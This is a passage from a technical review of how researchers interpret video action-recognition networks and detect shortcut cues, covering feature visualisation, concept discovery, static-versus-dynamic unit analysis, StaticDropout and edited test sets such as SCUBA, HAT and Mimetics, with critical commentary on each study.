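| X3D-M | 33.2 / 5.6 | 73.4 / 59.8 | 90.3 / 82.5 |
| Video Swin-B | 25.6 / 2.2 | 71.2 / 58.6 | 87.4 / 74.3 |

In the first column, each network assigns fewer than half of the videos to the target class, which is surprisingly low. Another class unit may have responded even more strongly, or the adapted version may have needed more tuning, so the table may overstate the advantage of LEAPS.

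A high score also does not mean that a video shows the action. If two networks trained on Kinetics had both learned to recognise diving from the presence of a pool, a video of a pool with no diver would score highly on both. The verifier's score is especially weak evidence for the full method, because the verifier's own statistics helped shape the video.

The synthesised videos concentrated on the objects for eating spaghetti and throwing a ball, and on the person for ballet and running on a treadmill. Stergiou and Deligiannis found that the objects and people shown did not differ significantly between networks. This may be because the networks learned the same things from Kinetics, or because each comparison used the same stimulus video for every network.

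### Content that comes from the stimulus video

The last point matters for finding shortcuts because moving eyes in the result may come from the stimulus clip rather than the lipstick unit, as with the reference images in *VITAL*. The priming loss compares averages over the whole video, so it does not copy the position of a face or the order of events. But a channel that responds to skin, or to sideways movement, will have a high average for this clip, and the loss will push the result towards that average.

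Stergiou and Deligiannis argue that the stimulus does not constrain the result. Several runs for "bartending" from one stimulus video gave visibly different videos. In the stimulus for "playing trumpet", more than half of the trumpet is hidden, and they cite the synthesised videos as evidence that the method can still produce features relevant to the class. Any part of the trumpet that appears in the synthesised videos but not in the stimulus must come from the inverted network or the verifier.

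Their other results suggest that reaching the target class depends largely on the stimulus. When they applied the priming loss only to the first 80% of the layers of the 3D ResNet-50, the network assigned 69.3% of the videos to the target class instead of 86.7%. When they applied it only to the first 20%, the figure was 19.0%, although the objective still rewarded the program for reaching the target class.

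They also tried averaging over many stimulus videos instead of using the regularisers, and this worked about as well once there were enough videos. Averaging would dilute the peculiarities of a single clip but preserve any dataset bias.

Choosing the stimulus deliberately would make the method more useful for diagnosis. A researcher who suspects that the network uses eye movement as a shortcut for lipstick could prime it only with lipstick clips in which the eyes stay still. Moving eyes in the result would then be much better evidence that the movement came from the network rather than the stimulus. The researcher could also keep the stimulus and change the target class to eye make-up, because features that appear in both videos may have nothing to do with lipstick.

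### Splitting a preferred input into a still image and its movement

In *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Li (2025) use activation maximisation to generate the preferred input without a stimulus video, then separate its appearance from its movement.

In the first stage, the program optimises a 16-frame video from noise to excite one kernel. In the second, it looks for a single image I, the static factor, and a deformation field D_t for each frame t, such that

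V_t(p) ≈ I(p + D_t(p))

V_t(p) is the colour of the preferred input at position p in frame t. The deformation field D_t specifies where in the static factor to fetch that colour. If D_t is 3 pixels to the right at column 10, the colour comes from column 13. If the rightward displacement is 0, 1, 2 and then 3 pixels over four frames, the pattern moves left by one pixel per frame. Li and Li display this movement by subtracting each deformation field from the next, using colour for direction and brightness for speed.

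Many combinations of images and displacements could reproduce a video about equally well, so the program also penalises roughness in both and keeps the image close to the first frame. Finding the image and displacements without first optimising an ordinary video often produced nothing meaningful.

Li and Li visualised kernels in two classifiers, I3D trained on Kinetics-400 and C3D trained on Sports-1M. They also visualised kernels in a model trained on UCF101 to compress and reconstruct videos. Many kernels preferred patchy textures that jitter, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions. In deeper layers, the movement was more complex and varied more from frame to frame. Li and Li judged the results by eye because nobody knows the correct preferred input of a kernel. They did not visualise any class units.

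The split would allow a simple test of how much a class unit relies on static and motion cues. One could repeat the static factor in every frame and compare the class score with the score for the moving version. If "applying lipstick" scored 10 with movement and 9 without it, the unit would be responding mostly to static cues, at least near its preferred input. If the score fell to 2 without movement, movement would matter, and one could restore it in one region at a time to see whether movement of the eyes or the applicator raised the score.

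The split does not suit every kind of change. When an eye closes, the eyelid covers what was visible, and the program can only imitate this by stretching the surrounding skin. A flash of light or a splash is not a displacement of existing pixels. The second stage does not check whether the reconstructed video still excites the unit, so one would have to measure this before interpreting the parts. Li and Li reject ordinary optical flow because it assumes that neighbouring pixels move alike, but their own roughness penalty also favours similar motion in neighbouring pixels.

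### Concepts in video transformers

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) presents Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), a method that searches for patterns in a transformer's response to real videos. Its pictures therefore contain nothing synthetic, and it needs no list of concepts in advance.

The program runs 30 videos through the network and examines every attention head (each attention layer has several, which work in parallel). Within each video, it groups neighbouring positions with similar features into tubelets, which are segments that extend over space and time. A tubelet might cover a hand across ten frames. The program averages the features inside each tubelet, then clusters the tubelets from all the videos. Each cluster is a concept, and a person can see what it covers by viewing the videos with its tubelets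 highlighted.

Erasing a single concept usually reduces a transformer's accuracy only slightly, because other concepts contain similar information. Kowal and colleagues therefore rank concepts by erasing a large random selection at once, across all layers, and repeating this 4,000 times. They score each concept by how much accuracy drops in the rounds when it is erased.

Kowal and colleagues applied VTCD to VideoMAE, a transformer trained on Something-Something to classify actions. For the class "dropping something into something", the most important concept covered the object until it was released, then both the object and the container. The second covered the container but not the object, in a ring-like shape. They think these concepts help the network distinguish dropping something into something else from dropping it behind or in front of it. The third covered a fixed region of the frame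 regardless of what happened there.

Although the container is a static cue, the action requires it, so its high rank is not evidence of a shortcut. The ranking cannot be used to separate shortcuts from relevant cues, because erasing either would reduce accuracy on ordinary test clips. Someone still has to check whether the highly ranked concepts belong to the action.

Kowal and colleagues also removed the third of VideoMAE's heads that were least important for six classes involving spilling. Accuracy on these classes rose from 37.1% to 41.4%, so some of the removed heads had apparently been lowering accuracy. Since they chose the heads by their effect on training clips, this kind of pruning would tend to keep a shortcut that works on those clips.

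Kowal and colleagues mention that VTCD's segmentation favours compact regions and has difficulty with concepts that are spread out. This could make it hard to capture scenery that fills the background or a camera movement that affects the whole frame.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also breaks a network's activations into parts that people can inspect. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) apply this method to DINOv2, which learned from still images, and to VideoMAE before any training on action labels. At each position, 768 activations become 6,144 features, of which only 64 are active.

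On Something-Something videos, one feature responded to flat surfaces during holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. Another responded to the hand in "pushing something off the table". But few features were specific to one action. Of the eight clips that activated a feature most, on average fewer than two had the most common label.

The features also flickered. A feature that seems to represent a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6, because slight changes in the activations can alter which 64 features the program keeps. Dokme and Vishwanath reduced the flickering by rewarding similar features at the same position in consecutive frames.

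They then trained a simple classifier on the features and set the most heavily weighted ones to zero. In the version that rewarded consistency, removing ten features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, whereas removing ten random ones had no such effect. One could look for shortcuts the same way, by removing the flat-surface feature and checking which actions lose accuracy. Dokme and Vishwanath do not do this and name no dataset artefact. Their classifier was also added on top of a fixed network, so it may use different cues from a network trained end to end on action labels.

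Where a feature is active can also be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that in image transformers, the patch where a feature is active often does not cause the activation, because attention brings in information from the whole image. One feature that seemed to represent an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose. A video feature that is active on a hand could likewise depend on the table beneath the hand, or on something visible a second earlier.

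### A retreat classified as a kick

The clearest dataset artefact in this recent work was found using counterfactual videos, which are real videos changed slightly so that the network assigns them to a different class. Delzer and Bender note that if the change has nothing to do with what defines the new class, the network may have learned a shortcut.

*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind Temporal Segment Networks) generates such videos with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a video. This model also takes an image as the first frame, so different noise gives different continuations of the same scene. The method first adjusts the noise until the output resembles the original video, then adjusts it further until the classifier predicts the target class, with a penalty that keeps the colours similar. The diffusion model receives the same text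 prompt for every class, so the class name cannot influence the video.

Wang and colleagues tested a Video Swin transformer trained on NTU RGB+D, a dataset with 60 action classes. When they generated videos for the "kicking" class, the results consistently showed someone stepping backwards and nobody kicking. In the training videos, they found that many of the kicking clips show two people, one who kicks and one who moves back to dodge. They conclude that the classifier mistakes the second person's movement for the kick.

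As in the make-up case, the suspected shortcut is a motion cue that accompanies the action but isn't part of it. The evidence is better here because Wang and colleagues confirmed that the pattern exists in the training videos. The classifier also labelled complete, realistic videos as kicking although they contained no kick.

The classifier was right on only 54.2% of test videos, so it may make mistakes that a better one would not. Wang and colleagues had also adapted the diffusion model to the same training videos, which made retreats easy for it to generate. This could explain why the program found a retreat rather than some other incorrect movement, but not why the classifier classified it as a kick. Invisible pixel patterns might also have helped change the prediction, although the classifier was trained on such patterns to make it less sensitive to them.

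Wang and colleagues do not report how many videos they generated for this class, and they did not test the classifier on real videos of people stepping back or try to repair it. To test whether a retreat is enough to trigger the "kicking" label, one could film people stepping back when no one is kicking and count how often the classifier predicts it. Hiding the person who dodges in real kicking clips, and checking whether the "kicking" score falls, would show whether the classifier relies on the retreat to recognise a kick.

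Generating one four-second video takes about two hours on a large graphics processor, so checking every class this way would be slow. The method also keeps the original first frame, so it is much better suited to finding motion cues than scenery cues. For example, if a classifier recognised diving by the pool, a counterfactual that starts in a living room would be unlikely to reveal this, because the method would have to add a pool to the room.

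## Counting the units that respond to still and to moving content

Different viewers may interpret a preferred input differently. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) instead measure how many of a network's units carry static information and how many carry dynamic information. By "dynamic" they mean anything that takes more than one frame to see, which includes movement and also changes without movement, such as a light flashing in place.

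### Pairs of videos that share only one kind of information

The method compares a unit's responses to two versions of the same video. In a static pair, the two versions contain the same frames in different random orders. In a dynamic pair, the frames keep their order, but a program gives each version different colours, brightness and textures without changing the movement. For a diving video, a shuffled version still shows the platform, the water and the diver's poses, but no continuous fall. A restyled version shows the fall, but the water might be orange.

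Shuffling does not suit networks that take optical flow as input, so for these Kowal and colleagues kept the colour image and randomly changed the direction and size of the flow. They used this method on networks that outline moving objects. It would also suit the two-stream network of Feichtenhofer and colleagues, but all the action classifiers in the study use only colour frames.

Kowal and colleagues use "unit" to mean a whole feature map. They average its activation over all positions and frames, which gives one number for each version of each video.

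### From correlations to four kinds of unit

If a unit depends on static information, the videos that activate it strongly in one order should also do so in another. Kowal and colleagues measure this with the correlation coefficient

s_F(i) = Cov(z₁(i), z₂(i)) / √(Var(z₁(i)) · Var(z₂(i)))

Here F is the kind of pair, static or dynamic, and z₁(i) and z₂(i) are unit i's responses to the first and second versions across all the videos. The coefficient is 1 if the two responses rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

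The goal is to measure mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. Assuming that the two responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation s, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − s²). This grows with the strength of the correlation, so the correlation can be used as a simple substitute.

The following table shows invented responses of one unit to three versions of four videos.

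| Video | Style A, original order | Style A, shuffled | Style B, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each column has an average of 2.5, and its squared differences from that average add up to 5. For the static pairs (the first two columns of numbers), the products of the differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. For the dynamic pairs (the first and third), the products add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

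Kowal and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5, halfway between no correlation and a perfect one. The unit in the example is above it only for static pairs, so it is a static unit. If its correlations were 0.2 for static pairs and 0.7 for dynamic pairs, it would be dynamic. With 0.8 and 0.7 it would be joint, and with 0.2 and 0.1 it would be residual, meaning that neither kind of information explains its response. Raising the threshold to as much as 0.8 produced more residual units but did not change which classifiers had dynamic ones.

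A separate measure describes a whole layer. It uses the average static correlation S_static, the average dynamic correlation S_dynamic, and a third score for pairs of identical videos, which is always 1. (The published formula has a sum over units, but identical pairs could not then score 1, so it must be an average.) The share of each kind F is

exp(S_F) / (exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1))

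Kowal and colleagues express this as a percentage of units, which is easy to misread. A layer in which every unit had a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0 would come out as 42.2% static and 15.5% dynamic, although none of its units was dynamic. Differences of a few percentage points can therefore be substantial.

### Results by architecture

The single-stream networks trained on Kinetics were biased towards static information at every layer. They included two transformers, 3D convolutional networks such as I3D, and C2D, whose filters cover one frame at a time. Their last layers had mainly static and joint units. The share of dynamic units in the transformers rose until about halfway through the network and then levelled off or fell slightly.

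The 3D networks had about the same dynamic share as C2D. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the 3D networks do not capture sufficiently complex dynamics. But C2D can hardly have learned much about movement, so its dynamic share probably comes from something that survives restyling, such as the outlines of objects. In an extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), they acknowledge that shape confounds the two kinds of information, because seeing an object move also reveals its boundary. A unit that responds to the outline of a piano might respond similarly to shuffled and restyled versions of a video, and so count as joint even though the outline is a static cue.

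The main exception to the static bias was SlowFast, a network with two branches that read the same colour video at different frame rates. Its fast branch had many dynamic units, more than the same branch had when trained alone (FastOnly). Connections pass information from the fast branch to the slow one. In a version whose slow branch reads four frames, the dynamic share of that branch's last layer was 24.2%, compared with 21.6% for the slow branch trained alone (SlowOnly).

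### Results by training dataset

Kowal and colleagues compared networks trained on Kinetics, Something-Something and Diving48 to see how much the training videos matter. Diving48 covers 48 types of competitive dive and is intended to make motion necessary for classification. The table gives the shares in the last layer. The average correlations in its last two columns come from applying the formula for the shares in reverse.

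| Network and training dataset | Static share | Dynamic share | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| SlowOnly, Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| FastOnly, Kinetics | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FastOnly, Diving48 | 27.3% | 23.8% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
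| FastOnly, Something-Something | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Kowal and colleagues find it surprising that Diving48 led to about as much dynamic information as Kinetics, and they recommend Something-Something as a better test of whether a network captures movement. But the higher dynamic shares for Something-Something reflect a loss of static information more than a gain in dynamic information. In SlowOnly, the dynamic correlation is nearly the same for all three datasets, and only the static correlation falls. In FastOnly, the dynamic correlation is even lower for Something-Something than for Kinetics.

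This was not true in the first paper, where the SlowOnly network trained on Something-Something had a dynamic share of 28.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. The extended version lowered the share to 23.6% but made the same recommendation.

A different experiment supports the recommendation better. Kowal and colleagues trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames, which leaves them only static information to learn from. Accuracy fell much more on Something-Something than on Diving48 or Kinetics. This makes sense because Something-Something has classes such as moving something from left to right and moving it from right to left, whose frames look much the same. Shuffled frames of a dive still show whether the diver is tucked or straight. This static information is part of what defines the dive, so a network that uses it is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

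The individual units also differed between datasets. SlowOnly had only static and joint units after training on Kinetics, but had some dynamic and residual units after training on Something-Something or Diving48. Something-Something produced the most dynamic units in both networks, and Diving48 produced unusually many residual units. Kowal and colleagues suggest that residual units respond to something that is neither static nor dynamic.

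I think the uniformity of the diving videos is at least as plausible an explanation. A unit that responds to pool water would respond almost equally to every video in Diving48, so the disturbance from shuffling or restyling could outweigh the differences between videos and push both correlations below 0.5. Each network was tested on pairs made from videos like its own training data (restyled ActivityNet videos for the Kinetics network), so the comparison mixes the effects of training and test videos. Testing the Diving48 network on the ActivityNet pairs would help separate them.

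### How the shares change during training

Kowal and colleagues also tracked the layer shares of I3D and SlowFast during training. On all three datasets, the networks acquired most of their static and dynamic information in the first half of training. On Something-Something, I3D stayed balanced between the two throughout, while both branches of SlowFast soon became more dynamic than static. The curves plot layer shares, so they cannot be used to determine when individual static, dynamic, joint or residual units first appeared.

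A network can still be changing which cues it uses after the share of units that respond to still content stops changing. For example, the swimming-trunks unit that Nguyen and colleagues tracked seemed to switch from the ocean to the trunks. Both cues are static, so the share could have stayed the same while the network stopped using the ocean as a shortcut.

### Removing static or dynamic units

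A correlation shows that a unit carries some information, but later layers may not use it. Kowal's doctoral dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (2025), describes this limit and presents unit removal as a step towards a causal test. He and his colleagues ranked the units in the last layer of a SlowFast network, trained on Something-Something, by their static or dynamic correlation. They then set the activations of the highest-ranked units to zero and measured the network's accuracy on test videos.

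Removing the most dynamic units lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy fell by 5% more when the most dynamic 70% of units were removed than when the most static 70% were. These two sets must share at least 40% of all units, which can make the difference look small. Removing a smaller share, or only units high in one ranking and low in the other, would make the contrast clearer.

A similar test used MATNet, a network that outlines moving objects, and videos of camouflaged animals that are hard to see until they move. In the layers tested, removing units of the layer's dominant type harmed performance most. In one mostly static layer, removing the most static 40% of units reduced accuracy to zero. Static units can therefore be essential even when the task depends on movement, so a static unit is not necessarily a sign of a shortcut. Removing units and testing on ordinary videos cannot distinguish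 shortcuts from relevant cues, and neither can the concept ranking in Video Transformer Concept Discovery.

### StaticDropout

Kowal and colleagues also used the static correlation to change how a network learns. In ordinary dropout, the training program repeatedly switches off a random selection of units so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them. StaticDropout prefers to switch off units with a high static correlation. It chooses unit i with probability

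p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_k)

where s_i is the unit's static correlation and the sum runs over all units k in the last layer before the class units. The preference is mild, since a unit with a correlation of 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a correlation of 0. The program recalculates the correlations every 30 training steps, and a short final phase of training uses no dropout.

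The table shows the results for a 3D ResNet-50. SomethingElse is a version of Something-Something in which the objects used for an action in the test videos never appear with that action in training, so a network can't succeed by linking an object to an action. The dropout rate is the share of units that the program switches off.

| Training | Something-Something: accuracy | Something-Something: dynamic units | SomethingElse: accuracy | SomethingElse: dynamic units |
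|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 54.18% | 10.7% | 49.43% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary dropout, rate 0.5 | 54.55% | 18.2% | 49.79% | 17.5% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.1 | 55.19% | 56.9% | 50.38% | 34.2% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.3 | 54.55% | 53.6% | 51.16% | 45.1% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.5 | 54.01% | 80.0% | 50.06% | 51.4% |

StaticDropout changed the share of dynamic units far more than it changed accuracy. At a rate of 0.1, the share of dynamic units on Something-Something rose from 10.7% to 56.9%, while accuracy rose by one percentage point. At a rate of 0.5, four fifths of the units were dynamic, but the network was slightly less accurate than without dropout. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a network needs a balance of static and dynamic information.

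StaticDropout's best improvement was larger on SomethingElse, at 1.7 points over no dropout and 1.4 over ordinary dropout, as we would expect if it weakens the link between objects and actions. However, the table has three rates for StaticDropout and only one for ordinary dropout, which gives StaticDropout more chances to produce a good result. The table also has no margins of error.

The gain on SomethingElse was also uneven. Compared with ordinary dropout, StaticDropout at a rate of 0.3 raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on the 50 rarest classes but lowered it by 0.3 points on the 50 most common. This may be because a class with few training videos is more likely to have an object or background that matches the label by coincidence.

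Networks trained with StaticDropout also lost more accuracy when Kowal and colleagues shuffled the frames of the test videos, so these networks seem to rely more on frame order. But this test is not independent of the training, which used shuffled videos to decide which units to switch off, so the accuracy on SomethingElse is better evidence.

StaticDropout does not use a unit's dynamic correlation, so it is as likely to switch off a joint unit as a static one. Kowal reports that most of the networks had fewer joint units at higher dropout rates. Some of the lost units may have combined an object with its movement, which a network needs to tell brushing teeth from brushing hair.

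### Why the count would not have pointed to the eyes

The count measures an amount of information but does not identify what the information is about. If half of the units in a make-up classifier were dynamic, they could be responding to the applicator, the head or the eyes. The count also covers all classes at once, so one unusual unit for lipstick would hardly affect the figures for a network with 101 classes.

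A motion shortcut could make the result look better to researchers who want a network to recognise movement. They may find many dynamic units, but some of these may respond to moving eyes in lipstick videos, or to the person stepping backwards in videos of kicking.

A unit that responds to eye movement might not count as dynamic either. Shuffling a video's frames does not make motionless eyes move, and moving eyes still change from frame to frame. A unit that responds to any change around the eyes would therefore respond similarly to the original and shuffled videos, and would probably count as joint. A unit that responds to a smooth glance in one direction would more likely count as dynamic. StaticDropout would tend to suppress the first unit but not the second, although both support the same shortcut.

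A dynamic unit that responds to the right object may still respond to only part of its movement. The project page *Attention and Feature Representation in Spatiotemporal Networks* describes synthetic videos in which one object follows a set path among distracting objects. In preliminary results, a network could classify the movement with high accuracy without needing every frame, and attribution maps did not fully match the object's path. These results suggest that "dynamic" need not mean that the network follows a movement from beginning to end, although the project does not count units.

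Kowal notes that the measure covers only concepts that researchers define in advance, a restriction that Video Transformer Concept Discovery avoids. One could also combine the count with activation maximisation. For the lipstick class, a program could rank the hidden units by how much they add to the lipstick score, keep those with a high dynamic correlation, and compute a preferred input for each. If several of these inputs showed movement at the eyes and none showed an applicator at the mouth, that would be a good reason to edit the eyes in real videos.

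## Test videos in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class

To test a suspicion such as the one about eye movement, researchers have to find, film or edit videos in which the cue no longer predicts the class, and then measure how much accuracy falls.

### A four-cell test for eye movement

UCF101 probably has too few test recordings in which the usual pattern of eye movement is reversed, so filming new clips would be better. Suppose fifty people who do not appear in UCF101 each record four clips: eye make-up with still eyes, eye make-up with moving eyes, lipstick with still eyes and lipstick with moving eyes. They look at a fixed mark to keep their eyes still and follow a dot on a screen to move them. The brush is dry for safety. The room, lighting, camera and head position stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference between the four types of clip.

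For each clip, we compare only the lipstick and eye make-up scores and take the higher as the network's answer. Confusion with BrushingTeeth then doesn't count for or against the hypothesis. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented accuracies in percent.

| Invented outcome | Eye make-up, eyes still | Eye make-up, eyes moving | Lipstick, eyes still | Lipstick, eyes moving | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
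| Network relies on eye movement | 92 | 58 | 62 | 94 | 33 |
| Network ignores eye movement | 90 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Eye movement makes every clip harder | 92 | 70 | 92 | 72 | 1 |
| Network favours lipstick whatever the eyes do | 70 | 70 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

The drop is the average accuracy for the usual pairings minus the average for the reversed ones:

drop = ½(make-up still + lipstick moving) − ½(make-up moving + lipstick still)

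In the first row, this is 93 − 60 = 33 percentage points. The third row shows why the test needs all four cells. If we had filmed only eye make-up, we would have seen accuracy fall from 92% to 70% and attributed the fall to the shortcut. But accuracy on lipstick falls just as much when the eyes move, so the movement does not favour either class.

With fifty clips per cell, chance alone could shift the drop by about 11 points either way in the first row and about 8 in the second, if we treat the clips as independent. If we decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would make eye movement an important cue, the first outcome would support the hypothesis, because the low end of its range is 22 points. The second would refute it, because the high end of its range is 10 points, though eye movement might still have a small effect.

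Accuracy could also fall in only one of the reversed cells. If it fell for eye make-up clips with moving eyes but not for lipstick clips with still eyes, the applicator at the mouth might be enough to keep the lipstick score higher in the lipstick clips. Recording both scores for each clip would show whether this happened. It would also show whether eye movement raises the lipstick score, lowers the eye make-up score, or does both, which the preferred inputs did not establish.

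The same fifty people could record a second set of videos in which the eyes stay fixed and the head either sways or stays still. If the drop appears only in this set, the moving eyes in the preferred input were probably part of a moving head.

### Replacing the background and stopping the action

Filming new clips for every suspected shortcut would be slow, and most existing tests instead edit clips from standard datasets. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* introduces two sets of test videos made this way. SCUBA tests for static cues in the background, and SCUFO tests for static cues in the foreground, such as a swimsuit or a guitar.

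To make a SCUBA video, a program keeps the person and replaces everything else with one unchanging picture:

new frame = m × original frame + (1 − m) × background picture

The mask m is 1 at foreground pixels and 0 elsewhere. The backgrounds come from three sources: photographs of places, artistic scenes from an image generator, and random wavy stripes. Each of the 910 test clips from UCF101 appears on five backgrounds from each source.

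A SCUFO video repeats one random frame of a SCUBA video for the whole clip, so it shows the same person, clothes and equipment without any motion. A good network has high accuracy on SCUBA, because it can do without the original background, and low accuracy on SCUFO, where it would have to name the action from a person who isn't moving. Li and colleagues combine the two results into contrasted accuracy, the share of videos that a network gets right in the SCUBA version and wrong in the matching SCUFO version.

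The table gives results in percent for three networks. TSM is a convolutional network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames, Swin-T is the smallest Video Swin transformer, and UniFormerV2 is a much larger network. The last column is for conflict videos, in which two cues indicate different classes.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary test | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy | Conflict videos |
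|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM, UCF101 | 94.62 | 25.60 | 4.21 | 21.83 | 27.68 |
| Swin-T, UCF101 | 96.21 | 42.31 | 5.78 | 36.82 | 44.65 |
| UniFormerV2, UCF101 | 98.18 | 63.65 | 38.73 | 26.45 | 47.58 |
| Swin-T, HMDB51 | 73.92 | 43.93 | 20.46 | 27.84 | 36.58 |
| UniFormerV2, HMDB51 | 82.94 | 61.73 | 50.75 | 15.43 | 34.10 |

The results for UniFormerV2 show why one test is not enough. On HMDB51, it beats Swin-T by nine points on ordinary clips and by almost eighteen on SCUBA, so it seems to depend less on the background. But it also classifies half of the frozen videos correctly, and its contrasted accuracy is about half that of Swin-T. Li and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining, which started from CLIP, a model trained on still images paired with text.

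Swin-T's score on UCF101 falls from 96% to 42%, but the two figures cover different clips. The first is for all 101 classes, while the second is for SCUBA videos from only the 24 classes for which outlines of the people were available. According to the supplement, these outlines are boxes, so some of the original background may remain around the person. A low SCUFO score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a frozen person in front of stripes is unlike anything in the training data, and the network might fail on it even if clothing influences its decisions on ordinary clips.

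Even so, these videos show differences that the ordinary test barely shows. Li and colleagues compared eight methods of training a network, including their own, StillMix. The scores differed by roughly two points on the ordinary test and by more than fifteen on the edited videos.

### Adding a still actor from another class

To make a conflict video, Li and colleagues start with a SCUBA video that has a striped background. They take a random frame from a video of another class, cut out the person, and paste this still figure into every frame where it doesn't overlap the moving person. In one example, someone drives a golf ball next to a frozen tennis player. The correct label is still the action of the person who moves.

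We should compare these videos with the striped SCUBA videos they came from, not with the SCUBA average in the table. For Swin-T, the still figure lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 44.7% on UCF101 and from 44.8% to 25.3% on Kinetics. It made almost no difference for TSM on UCF101.

Some of this loss could come from having a second person in the picture, regardless of that person's apparent action. Li and colleagues therefore also compared only the scores of the two actions in each video. Swin-T gave the moving person's action the higher score in 81.9% of the UCF101 videos and 72.8% of the Kinetics videos. In more than a quarter of the Kinetics videos, it scored the action suggested by a single frozen pose above the action shown in full. A useful further control would be to paste in a still person from the same class as the moving one, which would add a second person without a conflicting action.

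### Removing or swapping people

The Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) edits videos in a similar way without hand-drawn outlines. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) used it to test 74 networks trained on Kinetics. One program finds the people in each frame, and another removes them and fills the gaps with plausible background. HAT then produces videos with only the background, videos with only the people on a plain colour, and Action-Swap videos, which place the people from one clip on the background of another.

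The plain colour is the average for the whole dataset. The clip's own average colour would have revealed too much about the scene, since green suggests a sports field and blue suggests water.

With the people removed, the networks kept about 70% of their original accuracy. With only the people visible, they were correct about 20% of the time. When the background came from another class chosen at random, they predicted the person's action in 16.8% of the videos on average and the background's action in 29.5%.

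The choice of background matters a great deal. Chung and colleagues used a scene classifier to rank classes by how similar their scenes were, then took backgrounds from the same class, similar classes, and very different classes. The table shows the results for one of their best networks, a version of SlowFast that classified 78.1% of the unedited validation clips correctly.

| Source of the new background | Labelled with the person's action | Labelled with the background's action |
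|---|---|---|
| Same class | 69.6% | (same action) |
| Class with similar scenes | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random other class | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Class with very different scenes | 15.4% | 40.0% |

With a random background, the network gave 48% of the videos a label that fitted neither the person nor the background. The network therefore does not simply label videos by their background.

HAT's definition of "background" also makes models look more reliant on scenery than they are. It includes the objects that people hold, so a person drinking coffee loses the mug, and a guitarist appears on the new background without the guitar. A human viewer might not recognise the action either. The background-only version of a guitar video, however, still contains the guitar. Chung and colleagues mention that cutting out a box around each person would keep more of these objects with the person, but would also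 keep some of the original scenery.

In an earlier experiment, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (*Mimetics*) covered everyone in the Kinetics videos with grey boxes. The accuracy of a 3D convolutional network trained on normal videos fell from 74.5% to 38.7% on the covered ones. They then trained a new network only on covered videos, and it classified 65.7% of the normal videos correctly, although no people were visible in its training videos.

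The 38.7% reflects the cues that the first network had learned to use, while the 65.7% reflects the cues available to any network trained on the dataset. A researcher who suspects that a particular trained network relies on a shortcut needs the first kind of experiment. Neither figure depends on scenery alone, since objects stay visible and the moving boxes still show where people are and how they move across the frame.

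### Mimed actions

In real videos of mimed actions, the usual objects and scenery are often missing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 such clips from YouTube, covering 50 Kinetics classes, to make the Mimetics dataset. They made sure that a human observer could recognise each action, and they use the clips only for testing.

A colour network scored 8.6% here, while a network of the same type scored 74.5% on Kinetics. A similar network that takes optical flow as input reached 11.8%, and a simple network based on features for estimating body posture reached 14.2%. In one clip, someone pretends to play the piano on a covered table. The colour network predicted "massage back", probably because the table looks like a massage table, while the flow network correctly predicted "playing piano".

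Weinzaepfel and Rogez also marked which clips still contained a helpful object or scene. Of the 584 clips with neither, the colour network classified 4.5% correctly and the posture network 12.7%. The colour network did better on classes with a small object or none (11.2%) than on classes with a large one (6.7%). This fits an object shortcut, because in the training videos a hand usually hides most of a small object, such as a toothbrush, but not a large one, such as a piano.

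Missing objects cannot explain all of the poor results. Mime artists exaggerate, for instance moving their heads a lot to show that they are reading a newspaper, and people in the training videos do not read like that. The colour network scored 4.9% on mime artists and 9.8% on everyone else. Kinetics also has separate classes for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. Training the posture network on only the 50 mimed classes raised its accuracy from 14.2% to 25.1%.

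### Taking away the motion, or everything else

*What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang et al., 2018) measured how much a 3D convolutional network needs motion. Removing the motion lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on UCF101 and 15 on Kinetics. But clips without motion also differ from the training clips in other ways, so Huang and colleagues trained a generator, without using the class labels, to turn a few frames into clips like those the network was trained on. When they also chose informative frames for the generator, the loss shrank to about 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics.

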